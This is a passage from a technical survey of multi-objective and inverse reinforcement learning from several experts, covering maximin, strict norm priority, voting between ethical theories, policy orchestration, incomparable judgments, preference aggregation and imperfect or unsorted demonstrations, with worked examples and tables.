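The maximin rule chooses the policy whose lowest component is highest. It picks (4, 4), because each of the other two policies leaves one expert with nothing. Its rationale is that nobody should be neglected for the sake of a larger total.

Deschamps and colleagues use this rule for the delivery company. To follow it within each run, the truck needs a memory of past deliveries, because whether it should serve A or B next depends on which client has had more so far. A policy based only on the current state of the roads and parcels can't do well. Some algorithms solve this by giving the policy a record of the rewards it has already collected, but this makes learning harder.

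The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst-off expert's return. For example, it ranks (4, 4) above (3.9, 100). An expert whom almost nothing satisfies would alone determine the agent's behaviour. Maximin also depends heavily on reward scale, which is partly arbitrary for learned rewards. It ranks (4, 4) above (8, 3), but multiplying the cleaner's reward by ten turns these into (4, 40) and (8, 30) and reverses the ranking. In MORAL, a judge's answers can correct for a bad scale, but plain maximin has no such correction. Researchers have still applied it to language models.

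### Strict priority

Sometimes one objective should always come first, as rescues did for the simulated judge in MORAL's Emergency test.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduce Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, a training method built around strict priority and named after the bolts that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a large AI conference, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025).

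The designer writes each norm in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "reach the market before sunset". A small automaton tracks each norm, and every violation adds −1 to that norm's component of the reward vector. The method punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance because many norms are conditional. In logic, "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent rewarded for satisfying this rule could collect reward by lingering on an empty road.

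The designer also ranks the norms. The agent should first minimize violations of the top norm, then choose among the policies that achieve this by minimizing violations of the next one, and so on. It pursues its main task using only the policies that remain.

Neufeld and colleagues implement this ranking with a weighted sum. Before training, an algorithm computes the policies that various weights would select and identifies the one that respects the ranking. Linear programming then finds the smallest weights that select this policy. So in a fixed, finite environment, the right weights can reproduce a strict ranking, but they must be computed for that environment.

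They prove that a policy that respects the ranking always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed weights respects it. If every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, a single policy minimizes the violations of each norm and the ranking isn't needed. However, the proofs discount later violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, one immediate violation counts as 1 and two violations ten steps later count as 0.70 together, so a policy that meets the guarantee may not have the fewest violations.

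The case studies involve a merchant who gathers wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. In one, the top norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to stay out of areas where bandits attack. The only way to the market leads through one such area. An agent with only the second norm circled near its home until time ran out. An agent with both norms crossed the first dangerous area but then avoided another, even though crossing that one too would have yielded more resources.

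The sunset norm was more important than the danger norm, but its computed weight was smaller (15.5 compared with 57.5), so ranking the norms by weight would reverse their priorities. This can happen because the weights also depend on how often the agent would break each norm and what it could gain by doing so.

Another case study tests a norm that applies only after the agent has broken a different one. The merchant should avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must hand over its goods. When the researchers forced the merchant through the first area, it gave up its goods and then avoided the second area. A third case study changes the norms during a run. The merchant may not cut wood, but after 15 steps it may do so if it has none. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second, and took no more wood. Because the agent learns a separate value function for each norm,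 the designer can switch norms on and off without retraining the agent.

These demonstrations use only a small map, yet computing the weights for the first case study took about two and a half hours on one processor core. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues think that extending the method to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, would be a major step forward.

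The rule itself is also open to objection, because strict priority lets the smallest gain on the top objective outweigh any loss on the others. This may be reasonable for norms, since many policies break the top norm equally often and the next norm can then be used to choose among them. But learned rewards are continuous numbers that almost never tie, so if MORAL ranked its experts this way, the experts below the first would have practically no influence.

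### Voting between ethical theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers a designer who doesn't know which ethical theory is correct. The designer gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is right. Each theory has a reward function, but the units may not be comparable. For instance, utilitarian reward can be measured by the number of people harmed, but this doesn't establish how many injuries are as bad as breaking a promise. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of its reward. The same idea could apply to experts, with each expert's share of influence in place of a credence.

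One of the two voting rules tested is Nash voting, which gives each theory the same budget of votes for a run. Each theory has a voting policy that learns to cast these votes for or against actions at each step to maximize that theory's own reward. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

This leads to tactical voting. In a simulated trolley problem, the agent can let a trolley hit several people or redirect it towards one person. Both theories put all their votes on their preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When a run contained two such dilemmas, the theories saved some votes for the second, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome. Nash voting also failed to compromise when a third option was available, except occasionally when the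 theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face.

Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating votes directly from each theory's expected returns. It divides these returns by how much they typically vary between actions, then weights the results by the credence in each theory. The table applies this to a single decision with equal credences. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or let it hit ten. Under the deontological theory here, only harm the agent causes counts, and pushing is the worst option.

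| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Switching wins, although neither theory ranks it first. But adding an option that is bad under both theories can change the result of variance voting. Suppose the agent can only switch the trolley to a track with one person or let it hit ten, and utilitarianism has a credence of 60 per cent. The agent switches. Now add a "doomsday" button that scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The button makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost vanishes after division, so the agent lets the trolley hit the ten. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their experiments, and Nash voting was immune to it.

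Ecoffet and Lehman connect this to economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no deterministic voting rule can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless it simply follows one voter. Variance voting respects unanimity. They suspect that Nash voting instead ignores irrelevant options but sometimes overrides unanimity, though they don't prove this.

Once training has settled, variance voting is also a weighted sum, in which each weight is the credence in a theory divided by the typical spread of that theory's scores. It chooses the switch in the table because some weights favour that option. It would never choose the (4, 4) policy. So it offers a way to set the weights when nobody can compare the units, but it doesn't overcome the limits of weighted sums.

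### Alternating between policies

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) combines policies instead of rewards. One policy maximizes the reward for the main task, and another comes from inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations that respect an unstated constraint. An orchestrator selects which policy controls the agent at each step.

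Noothigattu and colleagues tested this on the video game Pac-Man. The player gets 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating a capsule, the player can eat ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each. They chose "do not eat ghosts" as the constraint, which conflicts sharply with scoring highly because one ghost is worth as much as 20 dots.

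When an agent alternates between policies, an observer can see which one is in control at any moment. This is harder to work out for an agent trained on a sum of rewards. Alternating can also balance the objectives within a run. An agent that helps people for the first half of a run and cleans for the second may get close to (5, 5) every time.

However, two good policies don't always combine into a good one. If a person needs help five cells to the east and a dirty tile lies five cells to the west, an agent that switches policies at every step moves back and forth without reaching either. A well-trained orchestrator should avoid this, but it can still choose only actions that one of the policies proposes. Both policies might fail to propose going north, for example, even if the agent could do some helping and some cleaning there. Peschl and colleagues accept that MORAL is less interpretable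 than orchestration, but argue that learning from combined rewards lets it find Pareto-optimal policies. They also point out that someone has to set orchestration's trade-off parameter by hand.

The Pac-Man result doesn't show that alternation is necessary, because *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) reproduces the ghost-sparing behaviour with two other multi-objective methods, one of which uses a weighted sum. The game also has only one constraint and one main goal, so it is an easier test than a problem with two experts who want different things.

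### When a judge declines to choose

All these rules produce a choice even if the people involved find the options impossible to rank. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question whether one can always treat moral reasons as numbers and add them up. In their example, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but could save a drowning child instead. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still counts, which is why the person owes the friend an apology. A reward vector keeps the two considerations separate until someone adds them into a single reward, which records only the net result.

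Unlike in that example, sometimes neither reason clearly outweighs the other, so Drago and colleagues let a judge answer that two runs are incomparable. They cite psychological studies in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and an experiment in which people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to decide.

In their model, let δ be the vector of differences between the two runs, with one component for each objective. Each of the four possible answers gets a score:

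- First run better: half the sum of the components of δ
- Second run better: minus half that sum
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: γ × (distance of δ from the line where all components are equal) + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four answers. α and β describe how readily the judge answers "equivalent" and "incomparable", respectively, and γ describes how sensitive the judge is to conflict. For two objectives, the distance is |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. The table uses α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1.

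| Difference δ | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| (2, −2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| (2.5, −2) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| (2, 0) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The rows for (2, −2) and (2.5, −2) show how incomparability differs from indifference. If two runs were equally good, a small improvement to one should make it the better run. Here the first run improves, but the judge still can't choose between them.

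The last row shows a weakness in the model, which makes "incomparable" the most likely answer even though the first run is better on one objective and no worse on the other. This should be an easy choice, but the model measures how unevenly the runs differ across objectives, even when one run is at least as good on all of them. With two objectives, keeping γ below about 0.71 ensures that a clear preference is always more likely than incomparability in such cases. With three, γ has to lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ meets all of Drago and colleagues' requirements.

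Their proof that no sensible model has a convex fitting loss is easiest to follow with two objectives and differences of the form (x, −x). When x is very large in either direction, "incomparable" should be the most likely answer, and when x is 0, "equivalent" should be. Suppose the loss for each answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, were convex along this line. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat. This leads to a contradiction in four steps:

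1. "Incomparable" beats three other answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss levels off. Its probability must therefore be the same everywhere.
2. "Equivalent" is more likely still at the centre, so the constant probability of "incomparable" is below 1/2. Since "equivalent" is less likely at the ends than at the centre, its loss rises on both sides. A convex curve that has started to rise cannot level off, so the probability of "equivalent" falls to zero.
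3. At each end, the two preferences now share more than half the probability. Neither can be as likely as "incomparable", so both must stay above zero. Their losses level off too, which makes their probabilities constant.
4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. But "equivalent" is the most likely answer at the centre and has a probability of zero at the ends.

For two objectives, Drago and colleagues still give an efficient way to find the best fit in their model. Three or more objectives raise another problem, because infinitely many reward vectors predict exactly the same answers. The answers are enough to infer the sum of the objectives and to tell that the judge is torn between them, but not to identify each objective.

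MORAL could avoid part of this difficulty, because it gets its reward components from demonstrations and needs only the weights. One could describe a torn judge by a range of weights, such as 0.3 to 0.7 on helping, and assume that the judge prefers one run to another only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. An answer of "incomparable" would then help to estimate the range, whereas MORAL now forces a choice and treats it as evidence for particular weights. But the agent still has to act when the judge can't decide, so someone would need to choose a policy from those the range allows.

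### One judge for all the experts

Peschl and colleagues cite meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep control over what autonomous systems do, as a reason to let one person settle the trade-off.

A single judge also has practical advantages. A group's majority preferences can be cyclic even if each member is consistent. Suppose three judges rank runs A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no weights can match all three majority preferences. A single judge also has nobody to outvote and little reason to exaggerate. The test with the hostile judge suggests the learned rewards limit the damage a bad judge can do.

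However, the autonomy that MORAL protects is the judge's. The experts supply the rewards but have no say in how those rewards are weighted, and the judge can reduce an expert's weight almost to zero. In Arrow's terms, the judge is a dictator, because the judge's preferences determine the trade-off even if everyone else would prefer a different one. The judge need not be someone who has to live with the result. This may be fine for a household robot with one owner, but for a public service it isn't enough to say that a human made the decision, because people will want to know which human and why.

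The alternatives also require someone to rank the norms for strict priority, set the credences for voting, or fix the scales for maximin. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A survey would spread the authority more widely, but someone would still choose whom to survey and how to combine the answers.

### Combining several people's answers

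The simplest way to include more judges is to pool their answers and fit one set of weights with the Bradley–Terry formula. But Drago and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Ge and co-authors that the fitted weights can contradict a preference that every participant shares.

Suppose ten people all value both helping and cleaning. Six of them put a weight of 0.55 on helping, one puts 0.47 and three put 0.40, with the rest of the weight on cleaning. Each always chooses the run with the higher weighted total. When one run helps one more person and cleans one fewer tile than another, six people choose it. When one run helps ten more people and cleans eight fewer tiles, seven choose it. The only weights that match both results exactly are about −1.20 for helping and −1.60 for cleaning, so the learned reward penalizes both.

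MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, which rules out this answer, but the most likely of the remaining weights put all the weight on helping people. The agent would then give up five clean tiles to help one more person, a trade all ten people would reject. The fit fails because it treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's answers. If the disagreement were noise, a difference ten times as large should make the answers nearly unanimous, but here it changes only one more person's answer.

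Learning each person's weights separately and then averaging them avoids this problem. If every person's weighted total favours a run, the average of those totals does too. The economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument for weighted sums in 1955. If each person and the group have consistent preferences under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. This is a good reason to use weighted sums, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Its assumptions also allow fairness to matter to the group only through individual utilities. With equal weights, always favouring the helper is as good as tossing a coin between the helper and the cleaner, but many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

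### Experts who look ahead by different amounts

Even a weighted sum with agreed weights can become inconsistent over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) examines experts who discount the future differently. Most reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action.

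Suppose a patient expert has a discount factor of 0.9, an impatient expert has one of 0.5, and both have a weight of 0.5. In three steps, the agent will have to choose between giving the patient expert 1 point and giving the impatient expert 2. These options are now worth 0.5 × 0.9³ × 1 = 0.36 and 0.5 × 0.5³ × 2 = 0.125, so the agent plans to favour the patient expert. When it has to choose, neither reward is discounted, the options are worth 0.5 and 1, and the agent favours the impatient expert instead. To stick to its plan, it would have to shrink the impatient expert's weight relative to the patient expert's at every step. The reward would then depend on how much time had passed as well as on the current state.

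MORAL applies one discount factor to everyone's reward. This keeps the agent consistent, but the experts may disagree about how much future rewards should count, and the method applies the same discount factor regardless. This hardly matters in a delivery run of 50 steps, but it could matter a great deal if the experts disagreed about, for example, how much to spend on maintenance now to prevent breakdowns in ten years.

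### Incentives to exaggerate

Averaging people's weights also gives them a reason to misreport. Suppose one person wants a weight of 0.7 on helping and another wants 0.4. If both report truthfully, the average is 0.55. If the first person reports 1.0 instead, the average becomes 0.7, which is what that person wanted. The second person can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 0.5. The reported weights then no longer show what either person wants.

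With two rewards and an odd number of people, using the median weight removes the incentive to lie. If five people want weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on helping, the median is 0.5, and the person who wants 0.7 cannot raise it by claiming 1.0. However, the median ignores how far the other weights are from it. With three or more rewards, the medians of the separate weights may not add up to 1, and rescaling them can make lying worthwhile again.

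Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, every deterministic voting rule either sometimes gives someone a reason to lie about their preferences or always lets one person decide the outcome. Variance voting avoids tactical votes because a program can calculate what each ethical theory prefers, but with human judges the rule would have to rely on the preferences they report.

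Experts can also exaggerate through their demonstrations. MORAL's normalization gives more weight to the objections of experts who behave predictably, so an expert who knew this could gain influence by demonstrating stricter preferences than they hold. For example, someone who is sometimes willing to clean a tile could never clean one in their demonstrations. The judge's answers might eventually correct the weights, but they can't recover a preference that the demonstrations never showed.

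## What can be learned when demonstrations are ambiguous, flawed or unsorted?

Even an honest expert's demonstrations show only what the expert chose, not how the expert ranks the alternatives. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with one state and three actions, a, b and c, where the expert always picks a. Every reward function that ranks a highest fits this behaviour, so the demonstrations don't show whether b is better than c.

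This is harmless if the agent only has to imitate that expert, but it matters once a learner adds rewards together. In the table, a second expert always picks c, and the learner has wrongly guessed how the first expert ranks b and c.

| Action | Expert 1, true reward | Expert 1, learned reward | Expert 2, true reward | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
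| b | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| c | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Each expert values action b almost as much as their own favourite, so b is the obvious compromise. But an agent trained on the sum of the learned rewards picks c, which has no value to expert 1.

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their preferences than one who never does. Under the maximum-entropy model, expert 1 would pick b about 2.5 times as often as c, so a learner with enough data could infer that the expert prefers b to c. MORAL depends on such mistakes, which help only if they follow the model and happen often enough to measure.

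### Comparisons for meanings, behaviour for weights

MORAL learns rewards from behaviour and weights from comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do the reverse. They start with named values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and use comparisons to learn a reward function for each one. Together, these reward functions form a grounding, which is a model of what each value means for behaviour in a given setting. They then use IRL on a person's behaviour to learn that person's value system, meaning the weight the person gives to each value. They assume that people share the grounding and differ only in their weights.

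They give the example of a driver who can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, despite giving efficiency twice the weight, because it saves enough fuel to outweigh the lost time.

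The result depends on the units. If someone recorded fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights would favour the city. Learning meaningful weights therefore requires knowing how much better one route is than another on each value, as well as which is better.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues get this information from graded comparisons. For each value, the learner receives pairs of trajectories with a grade between 0 and 1:

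y = exp(A(τ₁)) / (exp(A(τ₁)) + exp(A(τ₂)))

where A(τ) is the trajectory's true score on that value. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but y is now a measure of strength and not the probability of an answer. Comparing the city route with the motorway gives a grade of 0.574 for efficiency and 0.310 for sustainability. The learner repeats three steps for each value:

1. A neural network assigns a reward to every step of the two trajectories and adds up the rewards.
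2. The formula turns the two totals into a predicted grade.
3. The learner adjusts the network to bring the predicted grade closer to the given one.

A grade of 0.574 corresponds to exactly one difference in score, ln(0.574/0.426) = 0.3, so a network that fits every grade perfectly reproduces every difference. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a shared constant, which doesn't change which trajectory a person prefers. Yes-or-no answers from someone who never errs would not determine the scale of the rewards, because rewards ten times as large would fit those answers even better.

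This result covers only the trajectories in the comparisons. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories determine that reward everywhere.

People cannot report a grade as precise as 0.574 by introspection. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, for example from 1 to 5, and that the learner could use the ratings in the formula in place of the true scores. One rating point then equals one unit of reward. If people use the whole scale for sustainability but give nearly every route a 3 or a 4 for efficiency, differences in sustainability will look larger than they are. The reward scales would then be arbitrary, like those MORAL gets from AIRL.

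Once the grounding is fixed, a person's behaviour has to determine only one number per value. The learner starts with arbitrary weights and again repeats three steps:

1. It combines the value rewards using the current weights and computes the maximum-entropy policy for the result.
2. It calculates how often this policy takes each action in each state, and compares this with the person's behaviour.
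3. It raises the weight of any value on which the person collects more reward than the policy does, and lowers the weight where the person collects less.

For example, if a driver's routes use less fuel than the current policy's, the weight on sustainability goes up. Behaviour is more informative here than in the one-state example because the grounding already ranks b and c on each value.

### Firefighters and Roadworld

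Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In Firefighters, an agent responds to a fire in a high-rise building. The two values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many people as possible, whatever the consequences). Evacuating people through an intense fire with little knowledge of the building scores well on proximity and badly on professionalism. Roadworld uses part of Shanghai's road network, and its values are sustainability, which depends on fuel, efficiency, which depends on travel time, and comfort, which depends on a penalty that is higher on faster roads.

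The learner had to recover the weights of six simulated agents in Firefighters and ten in Roadworld. Accuracy is the share of random trajectory pairs that the learned model ranks correctly, averaged over ten repetitions.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,200 | 714 |
| Graded comparisons per value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy, learned grounding with true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
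| Accuracy, learned grounding with learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |

Perfect grounding was relatively easy to achieve in Roadworld because the three numbers the network received for each road segment (fuel, comfort cost and time) were the true rewards. The network only had to match each number to a value. Firefighters was a harder test because its rewards follow rules that depend on the situation.

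The recovered weights also come from unusually good data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the learner each agent's exact policy instead of sample demonstrations, which amounts to unlimited data. In Firefighters, the agents even chose according to the same noisy model that the learner assumes. The tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how many human demonstrations it would need.

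One Roadworld agent had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The learner estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet the learned policy chose equally good routes for that agent from every starting point. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so an agent that cares only about time behaves much like one that cares about both. The error is harmless as long as faster routes also use less fuel. If electric cars weakened that link, the learned weights could produce routes the agent doesn't want. A MORAL-style query comparing a faster route with one that uses less fuel would help, provided the network contains such a pair.

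Named values make the result easier to read than MORAL's reward vector, in which each component mixes everything one expert cares about. But the method has to assume that people agree on what the names mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. MORAL can represent that disagreement because it learns a separate reward for each expert. The 2026 method would use the same fairness reward for both people, so their disagreement would wrongly appear as a difference in weights.

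### Demonstrations that nobody has sorted

MORAL needs labelled demonstrations. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) still relies on two datasets sorted by expert, such as one from a fast driver and one from an economical driver, to produce policies for the trade-offs in between. The method runs AIRL on each dataset, then learns new rewards under a penalty that keeps each one at a chosen distance from the two rewards before it, using a distance measure that ignores reward shaping. Repeating this with the newest pair of rewards gradually adds rewards between those of the two experts.

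They scored each set of policies by its hypervolume, the size of the region of returns that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. Pareto IRL's hypervolume was on average 9.8 per cent below that of agents trained on the true rewards, while AIRL trained on mixtures of the two datasets fell 26.9 per cent short. All the imitation baselines in this comparison learned from mixed data, and none trained on a weighted sum of two separately learned rewards, so the results don't show whether Pareto IRL improves on MORAL's simpler way of combining rewards.

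Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the labels. Their method, MOCI, assumes that the demonstrations come from a known number of expert types. Each type has its own weights, and all types avoid the same forbidden states. Drivers, for example, may prefer short or scenic routes, but none of them drives through a wall. MOCI starts with random weights and no forbidden states, and repeats three steps:

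1. For each demonstration, it calculates the probability that each type produced it. If two types are equally common and a route is four times as likely under the weights of one as under the other, the route counts 80 per cent towards the more likely type.
2. It runs maximum-entropy IRL for each type, with every demonstration weighted by these probabilities.
3. Among the states that no demonstration visits, it forbids the one whose removal makes the demonstrations most probable, and continues until the improvement falls below a threshold.

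Forbidding a state can make the demonstrations more probable because it leaves fewer alternatives. Suppose ten routes are equally good but the experts use only six. If the other four all pass through a state that the six avoid, forbidding that state raises the probability of each observed route from 1/10 to 1/6. Forbidding an unvisited state never makes the demonstrations less probable, so only the threshold stops the learner from forbidding every state the experts happened not to visit.

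This approach could suit prohibitions like the one on breaking vases, because no weight can outweigh a forbidden state. In MORAL, by contrast, a large enough primary reward can outweigh the experts' dislike of broken vases. However, MOCI can forbid only states that no demonstrator visited, so a single careless demonstrator can remove a prohibition that everyone else respects.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with ten demonstrations from an expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, both of whom had to avoid water. MOCI learned both preferences and the water constraint, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. On a grid of 25 cells, its mean squared error on the constraints was 0.027, or less than one wrong cell on average. Two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert had errors of 0.25 and 0.36.

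Separating the experts seems to explain little of that advantage. When Shah and colleagues limited MOCI to one type, its error over 50 runs averaged 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and the standard deviations were above 0.03. Adding the second type made each demonstration only about 3 per cent more probable. They treat the single-type version as a check on how well the model fits, but the feature that distinguishes MOCI from earlier methods seems to add little on this grid. Larger problems would also need a different search, because MOCI could not go through every possible layout of the delivery task one by one.

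### How much data do several experts have to provide?

In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) prove that behavioural cloning on data pooled from several experts can fail however much data there is. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state, without using rewards. In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among three actions, which pay (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.83, 0.83) on two objectives. One expert always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Both experts are Pareto-optimal, but a policy cloned from the pooled data takes each of their actions half the time. Its average payoff is (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than the third action on both objectives.

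Cloning each expert separately avoids this problem but wastes data, because each expert then has to demonstrate what to do in every state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose an algorithm between the two extremes, called MA-BC:

1. Find every state in which two experts' data contain different actions.
2. Pool the data from all the other states.
3. Train one policy per expert on the pooled data and that expert's own data.

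They prove that the policy for expert i falls short of some Pareto-optimal policy by at most

[C × (shared states) / N + (disputed states) / Nᵢ] / (e(1 − γ)²)

A state is shared if all the experts would act alike in it, and disputed otherwise. N is the total number of samples, Nᵢ is the number from expert i, γ is the discount factor and e is about 2.718. C measures how much more often expert i visits a shared state than that state appears in the pooled data, in the worst case.

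Suppose there are 1,000 states, ten experts disagree in 50 of them, and each expert provides 10,000 samples. If the experts all visit the shared states equally often, C is 1 and the expression in square brackets is 950/100,000 + 50/10,000 = 0.0145. Cloning each expert separately gives 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, about seven times as much. But if expert i often visits a shared state that nobody else reaches, C rises to 10 and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns one policy per expert from a fixed dataset can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

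The proof assumes a finite number of states, independent samples, and experts whose policies are deterministic and Pareto-optimal. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues expect experts to choose the same action in many states because of another theorem in the paper. If two deterministic policies are neighbours on the Pareto front, changing the first policy's action in one state at a time can turn it into the second, and every policy along the way is also Pareto-optimal. However, two experts from opposite ends of the front may not be neighbours and may disagree in almost every state.

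The policies that MA-BC returns are approximately Pareto-optimal because they approximate the experts. In the example with three actions, it returns one policy that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. Neither policy takes the third action, which many people would consider the best compromise. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as more generalizable than copying actions, and a learned reward vector can be used to train for new trade-offs. But IRL would also struggle in this example, because neither expert demonstrates what the third action is worth.

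Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of three grid environments. Cloning from pooled data never reached the Pareto front. Cloning each expert separately did, but it needed more samples than MA-BC. In one environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine's policy must trade off the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. With only five demonstrations per expert, MA-BC wrongly copied some of the treasure-seeking expert's moves into the time-saving policy, because the time-saving expert had not yet visited those cells. With 50 demonstrations per expert, most of these conflicts appeared in the data and the errors almost vanished.

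They also extend the theory to unsorted data. The learner finds the disputed states, where the data contain more than one action, and links any two actions taken in these states during the same trajectory. Each connected group of actions should belong to one expert. The additional error shrinks exponentially with the amount of data, but only if every pair of experts acts differently in every disputed state. This always holds for two experts but is a strong assumption for more, and no efficient algorithm is known for the problem that arises without it. Slips could also mislead the learner. If the helper once takes the cleaner's usual action in a disputed state, that trajectory can link their groups, and the learner would treat the two as one expert.

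In continuous environments, two experts almost never visit exactly the same state, so for a simulated drone, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues pooled data from nearby states if the actions were also similar. Pooling more widely helped when data were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. This version has no guarantee, and the researchers decided which actions were similar enough by using information about the experts' true controllers that a real learner would not have.

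### Experts who fall short

A policy cloned from a flawed expert inherits the flaws. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a learner can recover a good reward when every demonstrator is flawed. It assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward and differ only in competence. The method requires a declared upper bound on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds, so each new demonstrator can only shrink this set.

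The set always contains useless rewards, such as one that gives everything the same value. From the rest, the learner chooses the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a poor baseline, such as an agent that acts at random.

Suppose 20 drivers travel a road with 20 shortcuts. Each shortcut saves one minute, and each driver knows only one of them. In the pooled data, drivers take each shortcut one time in 20, so maximum-entropy IRL penalizes each one with a reward of ln(1/19), about −2.9. Suppose we instead specify that each driver is at most 19 minutes slower than the best possible, and use a driver who takes no shortcuts as the baseline. Ignoring the paper's scale normalization, the reward that satisfies every bound and gives the average driver the largest advantage over the baseline values each shortcut at exactly 1. An agent trained on this reward takes all 20 shortcuts,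 which no driver did.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the declared bounds are true. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, and the remaining error depends on how close the mixture is to optimal and how small its declared shortfall is. The second doesn't need a good demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's bound must rule it out, which requires bounds with little slack.

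They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, averaging over 20 random maps. In one condition, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's score under the learned reward falls below the best possible score under that reward, so 0 is ideal.

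| | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled, maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to score chains of arithmetic tool calls. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned model scored the correct response above a response with at most one error 75 per cent of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL did so 32 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

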